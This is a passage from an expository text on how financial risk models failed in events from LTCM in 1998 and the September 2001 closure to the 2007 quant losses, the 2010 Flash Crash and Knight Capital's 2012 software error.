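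On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on debt. Investors rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and spreads widened in many markets at once. LTCM traded in markets around the world, but most of its trades were bets that spreads would narrow. It lost $1.8 billion in August, leaving $2.3 billion of capital to support assets more than 50 times as large. Losses continued in September while its trading partners demanded more collateral. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

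In *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) concluded from public information that the fund had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on short-term history and concentrated its bets. Others blamed bad luck. The Independent reported that Michael Mussa, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke of a move of ten standard deviations and of a once-in-a-thousand-years event. These figures are inconsistent, since under a normal distribution a daily move that large would not be expected even once in the age of the universe. A model that gives such odds to something that has just happened is probably wrong, and markets had been through a worse day only eleven years earlier.

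### When many traders follow the same rule

When many traders follow the same rule, their trades change prices, whereas an infection does not depend on how many doctors use MYCIN. Suppose insured funds hold $60 billion and sell $12 billion after a 10% fall, as the typical model required. Suppose, for illustration, that these sales push prices down another 5%. That second fall triggers a further $6 billion of sales, which pushes prices down 2.5%, and so on. The total fall is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20%, twice the original shock.

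With $15 billion of insured money, the same calculation gives a total fall of only about 11%. With $120 billion, each round of selling is as large as the last, so the calculated fall never stops. Because portfolio insurance grew so quickly in 1987, prices from earlier years came from a market with far less automatic selling. This was concept shift, as defined in the first section, and the people using the rule had helped to cause it. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". There were enough buyers for ordinary sales, which encouraged many investors to adopt strategies that needed far more buyers.

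In LTCM's case, the selling spread through borrowing. When a borrower loses money, lenders ask for more collateral, and the borrower has to sell assets to provide it. Those sales lower the prices of similar holdings, and some of their owners must then sell too. Bookstaber notes that LTCM had little exposure to Russia. But investors who had lost money there raised cash by selling other assets, including Danish mortgage bonds, and LTCM had large positions in the markets where they sold. Russian debt and Danish mortgages became linked because the same investors owned both, which a record of past correlations would not have revealed. LTCM also held well over 10% of all open contracts in a few futures markets, which made it hard to sell without moving prices against itself.

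VaR limits can produce similar selling. In the example from October 1987, the volatility estimate roughly tripled in a day. A firm that had to keep its VaR below a fixed amount would need to sell about two-thirds of its holdings while others were also selling. Bookstaber thinks rising VaR probably worsened the Asian financial crisis of 1997 by leading lenders and potential buyers to pull back.

Jacobs (1998), in *Long-Term Capital's short-term memory*, compared LTCM with portfolio insurance within two weeks of the rescue. The evidence for crowded selling is stronger for 1987, when investigators could trace trades to particular portfolio insurers. Hedge funds did not have to disclose their positions in 1998, so nobody could add them up. Chan, Getmansky and colleagues (2007), in *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds*, acknowledge that all their measures of systemic risk are indirect.

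### Ordinary days and stress tests

One criticism of VaR is that it gives a loss threshold but doesn't measure how far losses could exceed it. With a 99% one-day VaR of $10 million, losses should exceed $10 million on two or three days a year, but the loss on those days could be $11 million or $1 billion. A model can therefore forecast the number of such days correctly and still miss the size of the most damaging loss.

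A long, profitable record can hide the risk of large losses in a crash. Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical fund that sells put options on the S&P 500, collecting a steady income in return for covering other investors' losses in a sharp fall. At actual prices from 1992 to 1999, the fund would have earned an average of 3.7% a month, compared with 1.4% for the index. It would have lost money in only 6 of 96 months, with a worst monthly loss of 18.3%. The record shows little of the risk the fund was taking because the period contains no month like October 1987.

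Bookstaber summarizes the critics' complaint as "VaR is a good measure of risk except when it really matters". But he defends VaR as a reasonable guide most of the time, and would choose it if he had to summarize a portfolio's near-term risk in one number. Replacing the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme events adds parameters to estimate, and he thinks risk managers learn little more from it than to be careful.

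Banks made a similar defence at the time. Glasserman quotes a 1996 Goldman Sachs report that describes VaR as a regular event the firm should be comfortable with, not a worst case. Chase wrote in its annual report for 1998 that VaR covered everyday conditions and stress tests covered abnormal ones.

Value at risk (VaR) models are reasonable descriptions of ordinary trading days. They are harder to defend when firms use them to decide how much they can safely borrow, as the managers of Long-Term Capital Management did, because the firms' positions also have to survive unusually bad days. International bank rules agreed in 1996 made a crude allowance for this by requiring capital of at least three times a bank's average VaR.

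Stress tests entered finance gradually. In 1988 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced a system that set traders' collateral by revaluing their portfolios under 16 scenarios, two of them extreme. In 1993 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and officials, recommended that derivatives dealers run regular stress simulations. The 1996 rules required banks that used their own VaR models to run stress tests.

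Mina and Xiao divide stress testing into choosing a scenario and revaluing the portfolio under it. Revaluation is mostly arithmetic, but they concede that there is no standard way to choose the scenario. One option is to replay a past crisis such as the 1987 crash. This can include events older than the data used to fit a VaR model, but it still assumes that the next crisis will resemble a past one.

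Bookstaber replies that crises have much in common. Stock prices fall, spreads widen, assets that usually move separately fall together, and the assets that are hardest to sell lose the most. A test that widened all of LTCM's spreads at once would have shown that its trades were largely a single bet, without anyone having to estimate how likely such a widening was.

A firm can test for a fall in prices, but it knows only its own positions, so it has to guess how many other firms will be selling. Bookstaber wants regulators to collect the positions and borrowing of the large investment firms. LTCM had about 75 trading partners in government bond financing alone. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, none of its investors, lenders or trading partners provided an effective check on the fund as a whole.

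## The market closure of September 2001

The risk models that banks adopted in the 1990s needed a new price for every trading day, but US stock markets produced no new prices for four trading days in September 2001. On the morning of Tuesday 11 September, before the markets opened, hijackers flew two airliners into the twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York. Both towers collapsed within two hours, and the markets stayed shut until Monday 17 September, their longest closure since the 1930s.

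The attacks destroyed offices, telephone lines and power supplies. Many firms' contingency plans then failed because they covered only the loss of a single building. Traders and risk managers also had models that needed US prices when there were none. This last problem is the closest to the subject of the previous section, but there is much less evidence about it than about the physical damage or the contingency plans.

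### Why undamaged exchanges stayed shut

Most exchanges could still use their buildings. According to *Potential Terrorist Attacks* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was not damaged. Neither were the organisations that clear stock trades, which make sure that buyers get their shares and sellers get their money. The American Stock Exchange was the only securities exchange that could not use its building, because dust had clogged the ventilation and there was no power or water.

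The exchanges' customers were much worse off. Thousands of broker-dealers (firms that trade for clients and for themselves) can use the stock markets, but a few account for most of the volume. Seven of the ten largest by capital had substantial operations in the World Trade Center or across the street. The attacks displaced firms that normally handled 40% of trading. One took over an entire hotel in midtown Manhattan and turned the bedrooms into offices.

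These firms also needed telephone and data lines. A third tower in the complex had collapsed onto a switching centre owned by Verizon, the main telephone company in Manhattan, cutting off about 34,000 businesses and homes. Verizon had to restore about 4.4 million data circuits. Officials at one exchange told GAO that lines would start working and then drop out throughout the week.

By Friday, firms with about 60% of normal order flow could trade, but regulators and exchanges decided this was not enough. Large investors usually have accounts with several brokers, but small investors often have only one, so some would have been unable to sell while others could. Nobody had tested the repaired connections, and officials feared opening the markets and then shutting them again would do more harm than waiting. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also did not want to send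 10,000 to 15,000 workers into an area where rescuers were still looking for survivors.

IPE, a magazine for European pension funds, questioned this explanation for the NYSE's four-day closure because a spokesman said the exchange had access to alternative trading sites. GAO, however, reports that the exchange had no backup facility for trading. Even if the exchange had a usable backup site, the brokers would still have been missing.

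Meanwhile, firms that had not received money they were owed could not pay others. To prevent a chain of defaults, the Federal Reserve provided banks with over $323 billion between 11 and 14 September. About $91 billion of this was direct lending, which normally came to about $100 million.

The exchanges and their members tested their connections on Saturday and reopened on Monday. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates that morning, and the SEC had made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 7.1%, the Nasdaq index 6.8% and the S&P 500 index 4.9%, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). It was the Dow's largest fall in points up to then, but only the 14th largest in percentage terms. A stress test that replayed October 1987 would have covered a fall three times as large, but not four days on which nobody could sell.

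The trading systems themselves worked. Powell of the Associated Press reported that the NYSE handled a record 2.33 billion shares on Monday, and GAO found no significant operational difficulties.

### Plans for the loss of one building

Most of the firms' contingency plans dealt with events at one address, such as a fire or a power cut. One large broker-dealer planned to move its staff a tenth of a mile. A government bond broker had its offices in one of the twin towers and its backup in the other. Some companies had rented emergency space from suppliers who had let the same space to several clients and could not house them all at once.

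Backup telephone lines failed for a similar reason. If a firm has two lines, each out of order 1% of the time, and the faults are independent, both are down together only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if both run through the same switching centre, a single event can cut them both. Some firms had bought lines from two companies without knowing that both used the Verizon building. Others had checked that their lines took separate routes, but the telephone companies later rerouted them without telling the firms, so a plan that was correct when written could be wrong a few years later.

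Some firms also found that their backup sites had lines to other firms' main offices but not to those firms' backup sites. Each firm's plan could have worked if the other firms had still been in their main offices. According to IPE, most institutions had tested their plans in isolation. Portfolio insurers had made a similar mistake in 1987, when each planned to sell without allowing for everyone else selling too.

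Planning and luck both affected how the futures exchanges fared after the attacks. The CFTC's *Report of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on the Futures Industry Response* (2002) describes how the New York Board of Trade lost its trading floor at the World Trade Center. After terrorists bombed the center in 1993, the exchange had set up a backup floor several miles away in Queens and kept its records there up to date. It reopened on 17 September with two trading rings instead of thirteen, so it traded the commodities in turn, starting with cocoa at 7:30 a.m. and finishing with orange juice at 5 p.m.

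The New York Mercantile Exchange had put its backup computers one block from the World Trade Center, where its staff could not reach them. But its main building survived, and on Friday 14 September it began trading through an internet system it had never used before. It resumed trading before the other exchange, even though its plan was weaker.

A simple fallback also worked well. More than 30 banks lost their connection to Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. Most reconnected over dial-up lines, and some read their transfers over the telephone. Banks normally reported $200 million to $400 million of transfers a day by hand, but between 11 and 13 September they reported about $151 billion.

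Airport security rules were also based on past cases. US airlines used a program called CAPPS to pick out passengers who might be a threat. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, it selected several of the hijackers, including Mohamed Atta and three members of his team, although Atta's selection was random. The airline had to screen a selected passenger's checked bags for explosives or keep the bags off the plane until the passenger had boarded. This made sense against a bomber who wanted to survive, but not against hijackers who were prepared to die. Before 1997, selected passengers had also gone through extra checks of their hand luggage, but the aviation regulator dropped these, mainly because of concerns about discrimination and delays. The extra checks might not have stopped the hijackers, because the airlines' checkpoint guide permitted knives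 with blades shorter than four inches.

### Options desks without US prices

The value of an option depends on how much the underlying price is likely to move before the option expires. Traders usually estimate this by taking the market price of an option that trades often and working out what volatility would make a pricing formula produce that price. They then use this figure, the implied volatility, to value other options. While no US options were trading, traders had no current implied volatility to use.

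*Equity derivatives markets brace for US opening*, published in the trade publication Risk during the closure, reported that options trading had almost stopped and that even in Europe, where the markets were open, a medium-sized order could move prices. Most global investment banks revalued their US holdings using European and Asian stock markets that usually moved closely with the American ones.

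For example, suppose a bank's US portfolio has usually moved 0.8% for every 1% move in a European index. If the index falls 10% while the US market is closed, the bank marks the portfolio down by 8%. The 0.8 ratio comes from days when both markets were open and reacting to ordinary news. The bank has to assume that the ratio still holds after an attack on New York, and cannot check this until the US market reopens.

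European prices suggested that US stocks would open about 10% lower. The S&P 500 fell 4.9% on Monday, about half that estimate, so assuming no change would have been just as close. By Friday 21 September, however, the index was about 12% below its level before the attacks, much nearer to the European estimate. The interest rate cut and the relaxed rules on share purchases may have reduced Monday's fall, which makes it an imperfect test of the estimate. For a bank deciding how much cash it might need, overestimating the loss was also safer than underestimating it.

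Clearing houses also had to choose a substitute. The New York Mercantile Exchange's energy and platinum division settled the trades from 11 September at the previous day's prices. The New York Board of Trade cancelled the cocoa trades made in the fifteen minutes before it evacuated the building. Both gave traders a definite outcome, but neither reflected how the market would have priced the news.

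### What zero returns do to a volatility forecast

Software that fills a missing day with the previous day's price records a return of zero. In the RiskMetrics formula from the previous section, each zero return simply multiplies the variance by the decay factor λ. After k closed days, the volatility forecast is

σ(new) = σ(old) × λ^(k/2)

For four days, this is λ² times the old forecast. With λ at 0.94, the multiplier is 0.884, a cut of about 12%. With λ at 0.97, it is 0.941, a cut of about 6%.

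| Length of closure | Cut in forecast volatility, λ = 0.94 | Cut in forecast volatility, λ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trading days | 6% | 3% |
| 4 trading days | 12% | 6% |
| 10 trading days | 27% | 14% |
| 21 trading days (about a month) | 48% | 27% |

The model therefore treats a closed market as a calm one, and its forecast would have been at its lowest just before Monday's fall. This is only an illustration, as there seems to be no public record of a firm that entered zeros in September 2001. RiskMetrics had documented methods for filling in missing data, which Mina and Xiao mention, so it would be wrong to assume that its users entered zeros.

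The effect would also have been modest. For a $100 million holding in an S&P 500 fund, with a volatility forecast of 1% a day on the evening of 10 September, the 95% one-day VaR is $1.65 million. Four zero returns reduce it to $1.46 million. The loss on Monday was $4.9 million, far more than either estimate. Monday's return would then have raised the volatility forecast to 1.54% without the zeros, or 1.47% with them, removing most of the relative difference.

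A larger error comes from using a one-day forecast. Someone who owned the fund on the evening of 10 September could not sell until the 17th, and was exposed to five trading days of news. If volatility grows with the square root of time, as it does when daily returns are independent, the five-day VaR is √5 times the one-day figure, or about $3.7 million. That is still less than the actual loss but more than twice the figure with zeros. To use it, a risk manager would have had to know the market was about to close, or to have considered beforehand how a week without trading would affect the fund's risk.

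Zeros can do more damage to an estimate of correlation. Suppose US and European stocks each have a daily volatility of 1% and a correlation of 0.5. European stocks then move 3% a day, up or down, for four days while the US returns are recorded as zero. With λ at 0.94, the estimated correlation drops to about 0.27. The two markets look much less related because only one was open, and a fund that owns both looks better diversified than it is. During the week of the closure, banks relied on the connection between these markets to value their US holdings.

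Historical simulation is less sensitive to the zeros. In a 250-day window, four zeros replace the four oldest returns, and the VaR barely changes unless one of the replaced returns was among the worst in the window.

### The comparison with Hurricane Sandy

A better-documented case is Hurricane Sandy, which closed the US stock markets on 29 and 30 October 2012. The index and risk-model company MSCI, which by then owned RiskMetrics, recorded a zero return for each day. In *When Hurricane Sandy Closed Wall Street*, Finger and Ruban (2012) checked whether this had harmed the company's forecasts.

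The analysis began with twelve market measures, two of them from markets that had closed. With λ at 0.97, the volatility forecasts for those two were slightly lower at the reopening than before the storm. None of the twelve then moved by more than twice its forecast volatility in a day.

Finger and Ruban also tested for the correlation problem, using indices with different amounts of exposure to the closed markets. The most interesting day was 1 November, when good employment figures lifted share prices. MSCI's US index rose 1.12%, just under the standard model's upper 95% limit of 1.13%. The limit was 1.85% in a second version of the model, which used the same volatilities but estimated correlations from three years of equally weighted data. Most of that gap probably did not come from the storm, since the formula implies that two zeros lower a volatility forecast by only 3%.

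The authors concluded that the zeros had done no visible harm and that the models had needed no special treatment. They worked for the company that sold the models, but they called their conclusion narrow and warned that a longer closure, or one in a more volatile period, could well require adjustments. The September 2001 closure was longer and came in a more volatile period. Markets were calm before and after Sandy, so the test was unlikely to reveal a problem even if there was one.

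### Why Treasury trades failed to settle

In the market for US government bonds, the disruption lasted for weeks after trading resumed. A trade settles when the seller delivers the security and the buyer pays for it, usually on the next business day. If the seller does not deliver on time, the trade is called a settlement fail. Fleming and Garbade, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, report in *When the Back Office Moved to the Front Burner* (2002) that average daily fails at the main dealers rose from $1.7 billion to $190 billion in two weeks.

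| Week ending | Average daily fails |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2001 | $1.7 billion |
| 19 September | $190 billion |
| 26 September | $105 billion |
| 3 October | $142 billion |
| 10 October | $63 billion |
| 17 October | about $18 billion |

GAO gives a much higher peak, over $450 billion on 12 September. That figure comes from the clearing house for government securities, which counted a trade as a fail whenever it had no report of delivery. Since communications were down, some of the trades it counted as fails may have been delivered.

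The first failures to settle trades had physical causes. Dealers had agreed about $80 billion of purchases and sales and $500 billion of short-term loans by the time trading stopped on 11 September. Brokers arranged most of the trades between dealers, without telling either side who the other was. Several of these brokers had offices in the twin towers, and the collapse destroyed their records. The clearing house recreated more than 2,000 trades as best it could from messages that dealers had sent. Bank of New York, one of only two banks that handled settlement for most large dealers, had lost many of its data connections, and one European bank complained to IPE that it had to "fly blind" for days.

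Fails also spread from one firm to the next. If A does not deliver a bond to B, B may be unable to deliver it to C, which may have promised it to D. To avoid this, B usually borrows the same bond from someone else. It lends cash to an owner of the bond, takes the bond as collateral, then delivers it to C and gets paid.

Whether B borrows the bond depends on interest rates. B receives no interest on the sale money while it is failing to deliver. If it borrows the bond, it earns interest on the cash it lends, at a rate specific to that bond. On a $50 million trade, B would earn about $2,800 a day at a rate of 2%, which is a good reason to borrow. At 0.1% it would earn about $140 a day and have little reason to avoid failing.

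After the attacks, the interest rate on cash borrowed against the most heavily traded five- and ten-year notes fell almost to zero, because few owners wanted to lend the notes. An owner who lends a note receives cash at this low rate and can lend the cash at the ordinary rate, keeping the difference. The Federal Reserve's cut on 17 September, from 3.5% to 3%, reduced that difference. Owners also saw how many trades were failing and worried that they would not get their notes back on time. Their reluctance to lend caused more trades to fail, which made them even less willing to lend, a process that a Treasury official called "self-compounding".

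The remedy depended on borrowing a security being less costly than failing to deliver it, which was usually the case. The attacks made a known weakness much worse. Rates on some notes had already come close to zero earlier in 2001, and fails had reached $35 billion a day in one week that May.

The Federal Reserve could lend securities from its portfolio, and on 27 September it raised its lending limit from 45% to 75% of its holding of each security. But it owned only $1 billion of the $12 billion ten-year note, so this added just $300 million to the supply. At 11 a.m. on 4 October the Treasury announced that it would sell another $6 billion of the note at 1 p.m. It did not need the money and had not held a surprise sale of this kind since it began scheduling auctions regularly around 1980.

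The following week, fails dropped by more than half. They had risen in the week before the sale, so the drop was probably not just the backlog clearing by itself. The rate on the five-year note rose too, although the Treasury had not sold any more of it. Fleming and Garbade suggest the sale may have changed expectations, since owners who believed the Treasury would step in had less reason to hold back their notes.

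They also discuss more permanent solutions, including a fee for failing to deliver. A fee gives sellers a reason to borrow securities even when interest rates are near zero, whatever caused the shortage. Dealers adopted such a fee in 2009, after another surge in fails during the financial crisis.

### How trading strategies fared

Some computer-driven trading strategies gained from the reopening and others lost. O'Reilly's *Exogenous Shock Risk*, an extract from a book on quantitative trading, explains that strategies based on market data tend to suffer when news from outside the market drives prices. Trend followers, who buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, were an exception in September 2001. Stocks had been falling since March 2000, so they were already positioned for a further fall. They were lucky that the shock also pushed prices down. After a long rise in prices,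 the same rule would have had them holding stocks when the market reopened.

Many mean-reversion strategies, which bet that recent price moves will reverse, lost money that month, as did many strategies that bet on some stocks doing better than others. Prices recovered much of their losses fairly soon, which suggests that some of the mean-reversion trades would have made money for anyone able to hold them longer. The extract gives no figures for these gains or losses.

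Hedge funds as a group coped reasonably well, according to an article in IPE by Owen Brolly of the research firm Global Fund Analysis, who had seen September returns for a few hundred funds. He gives their models little credit for this. Opportunities had been poor all year, so many managers had small positions when the attacks came and had less to lose. Funds that bet on company mergers going through did worse, because the attacks caused up to 20 deals to collapse.

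There is very little evidence that the closure itself caused algorithms to fail. These accounts describe results for the whole month, which combine the effects of the missing days with those of the attacks, the fall in prices and the interest rate cut. A strategy that lost money on 17 September might have lost just as much without the closure. To tell the difference, researchers would need firms' daily positions and a record of how their software handled the missing prices. No study with these data seems to exist. The options desks are the clearest case of models that lacked an input, and their staff noticed the problem and found substitutes.

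Human judgement had no obvious advantage on the larger question of what stocks were now worth. *How Sept. 11 hit funds* (Zweig, 2001) drew on interviews with dozens of leading figures in the fund industry in the days after the attacks. They were unsure whether the risk of owning stocks had permanently risen or the basis for valuing them had changed. In the terms of the first section, they were asking whether this was concept shift, which they could not have determined from any amount of past data.

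### The continuity rules of 2003

In 2002 GAO reviewed 15 exchanges, clearing organisations and payment processors. Four still had no backup site, and another six had one only two to ten miles from their main site. Nine had not ensured they would have enough qualified staff if an attack incapacitated the people at the main site. Only seven had fully tested their plans.

The usual advice was to list the possible threats, estimate how likely each was and what it would cost, and spend accordingly. That works poorly for events with no precedent, because their absence from the record is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. The alternative is to plan for a given amount of damage, whatever causes it. A bank can prepare to lose every office in a city without deciding whether a flood or a bomb is more likely.

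US regulators took roughly this approach. On 8 April 2003 the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a paper on recovering from a wide-area disruption. Under the paper's four practices, as the FDIC (2003) summarised them, clearing organisations and firms with a significant role in critical markets should identify the clearing and settlement work that those markets depend on, set targets for how quickly to restore it, keep enough staff and equipment far enough away to meet the targets, and regularly use or test the arrangements.

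The main clearing organisations had a goal of resuming operations within two hours. They had until the end of 2004 to comply, and the other firms generally had until April 2006, according to Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions* (2003). The paper also advised against backup sites that relied on the same transport, power, water and telephone networks as the main site, which addressed the problem of the shared Verizon building.

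Regulators had also considered making firms set aside money for operational risk, meaning losses from failed systems or outside events. *The Financial Market Consequences of 9/11* (Koss, 2002) examined how effective this would be. Such reserves can help a firm survive a loss, but they don't restore its telephone service or provide missing market prices.

The April paper covered clearing and settlement but not trading, a gap that GAO had pointed out two months earlier. In September 2003 the SEC asked stock markets to plan to resume trading by the next business day after a wide-area disruption. The markets closed for two business days when Hurricane Sandy reached New York nine years later.

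## Losses after calm years and the limits placed on automated trading, 2007 to 2012

US markets had several calm years after 2003, and house prices rose almost everywhere. Lenders sold many of their home loans to investors as mortgage-backed securities, which pass on the payments from a pool of loans. Rating agencies used models to judge how safe these securities were. The agencies' records of individual loans included regional slumps, such as California's in the early 1990s, but no large nationwide fall in house prices, which had last happened in the 1930s.

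### How a shared bad year changes the odds

Issuers divided each pool into layers called tranches. Junior tranches took the first losses, and senior tranches lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. The safety of a senior tranche therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together.

In a pool of 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, more than 10 loans default about 1% of the time if defaults are independent. Suppose instead that house prices fall everywhere in one year out of ten, and that the default rate rises to 20% in that year and is about 3.3% in the others. The average default rate is still 5% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 3.3% ≈ 5%).

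| Chance of | Independent defaults | Shared bad year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 defaults | about 1% | about 10% |
| More than 20 defaults | about 1 in 50 million | about 4% |

The error is largest for the tranche that looks safest. A correlation of only about 0.05 between any two loans, as in the second column, is enough to produce it.

If each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, ten years of records have a 35% chance of including no bad years. An analyst relying on records without a bad year would estimate a default rate of 3.3%, find no link between defaults, and put the chance of more than 10 defaults at about 1 in 2,000.

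Banks made the problem worse by bundling junior tranches from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations. Bundling reduces risk if the pools fail separately. In the example, a tranche that takes losses after 10 defaults loses money in about 99% of bad years and almost never in other years, so 100 such tranches from 100 pools are hardly safer than one.

The rating agencies allowed for some dependence between mortgage defaults. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), the official US inquiry, Moody's simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, and its analysts manually made the harshest ones more severe because they thought them too mild. Even so, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The issuers also paid for the ratings, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient.

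Some analysts had estimated the losses that a fall in house prices would cause. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) describes a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005 with a "meltdown" scenario in which house prices fell 5% a year for three years. The analysts projected losses of about 17% on a pool of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) in this scenario, but gave it a probability of only 5%. National prices eventually fell by more than a quarter. The analysts were roughly right about the link between prices and defaults, but they underestimated how likely the fall was.

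The loans had also changed. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to loans from a period when lenders sold fewer of them to investors. The model underestimated defaults on later loans, especially where the lender had collected few documents. A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check things that investors never see, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. The growth of the market that relied on credit scores therefore helped to cause concept shift, in which two borrowers with the same score and down payment could carry different risks in 2000 and 2006.

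### The stock-trading losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several market-neutral stock funds that owned no mortgages had some of the worst losses in their history. Such funds buy some stocks and sell others short (borrowing shares to sell them) in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

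The funds did not publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, trading more of a stock the further it was from the average. If the average stock rose 1%, it shorts one that rose 3% and buys the same amount of one that fell 1%. It makes money when such moves reverse.

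Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, as investors put more money into the same opportunities. Funds could keep up their returns by borrowing more. A fund with $2 of positions for each dollar of capital in 1998 would have needed almost $9 in 2007 to earn the same return. Khandani and Lo used a ratio of 8 to 1 for their more realistic version.

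| Date (August 2007) | Strategy without extra borrowing | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

By Thursday evening the leveraged version had lost about a quarter of its capital. A fund that kept its positions would have ended the week down less than 2% if its daily returns are added, or about 5.5% if they are compounded. Many funds had already reduced their positions, by choice or because lenders insisted, and missed much of the rebound.

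Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after mortgage losses. When a fund closes its positions this way, it lowers the prices of the stocks it sells and raises the prices of the shorted stocks it buys back, so other funds with similar positions lose money on both. Many funds held similar positions because they had searched the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial risk software. When those funds also cut their positions, the losses grew. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was failing, so including that crisis in the historical data would have made the strategy look safer.

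In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to simulate a much faster strategy that resembled market making and held positions for five minutes. The strategy made money on each of the ten trading days before 6 August, then lost money on the next six, with by far the largest loss on 8 August. They infer that some market makers withdrew, leaving fewer buyers for the funds that were selling. They also quote Rothman, an analyst who concluded that risk models had understated the danger because nobody had fitted them for conditions in which quantitative funds spread losses to each other.

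All this evidence is indirect. The paper was written without access to the funds' positions, and it warns that its account may be wrong. But sharp losses in a quiet stock market followed by a sudden rebound fit forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which CFTC and SEC staff released that September. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

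On most days this is a sensible way to avoid moving the price, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. On 6 May high volume did not mean that, because high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and try to hold little overnight, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

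Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute and the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 80,000, the algorithm sells 7,200, although nobody wants to own any more than before. The rule was simple and the algorithm followed it correctly, but higher volume no longer meant that more traders were willing to buy.

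The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m. the market had bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and cancel orders. The market reopened with a normal gap between bids and offers, and the price rose more than 40 points.

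The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after 2:45, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). The one-cent prices came from stub quotes, placeholder bids that market makers never expected anyone to accept. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* explains that the New York Stock Exchange had briefly stopped trading, which sent more orders to venues that were still open. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

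Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. The high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the order was for 75,000. The high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as before the crash, but the slower market makers changed theirs. This suggests that the fast traders' programs did not malfunction and that the order was far bigger than they would absorb.

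An early version of this paper supplied part of the official account, so the two are not independent. The data firm Nanex disputed the role of the mutual fund's algorithm, arguing that it never submitted orders for immediate execution. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of the algorithm's sell orders were for immediate execution. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the imbalance. A minimum price in the selling algorithm would have ended its part in the fall, whatever started it.

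### Knight Capital's software error

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 in an ordinary market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) attributes the loss to faulty software deployment. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that signaled when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they turned on Power Peg, which kept sending new orders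 after the customers' orders were complete.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of some stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in others. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails saying "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made those servers fail in the same way.

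The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million position limit, which could have contained the loss if Knight had connected it to the system that sent orders. Knight's monitoring screen did not show the limits either, so staff had to notice problems themselves. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have cut the loss to about $7 million, if the positions had lost the same share of their value.

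Such a limit works even when no one knows what has gone wrong, whether the cause is an old function on a forgotten server, a bad forecast or a typing error. Knight had instead fixed problems one at a time. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that the company responded only with changes aimed at that exact mistake.

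### Trading halts, price bands and order limits

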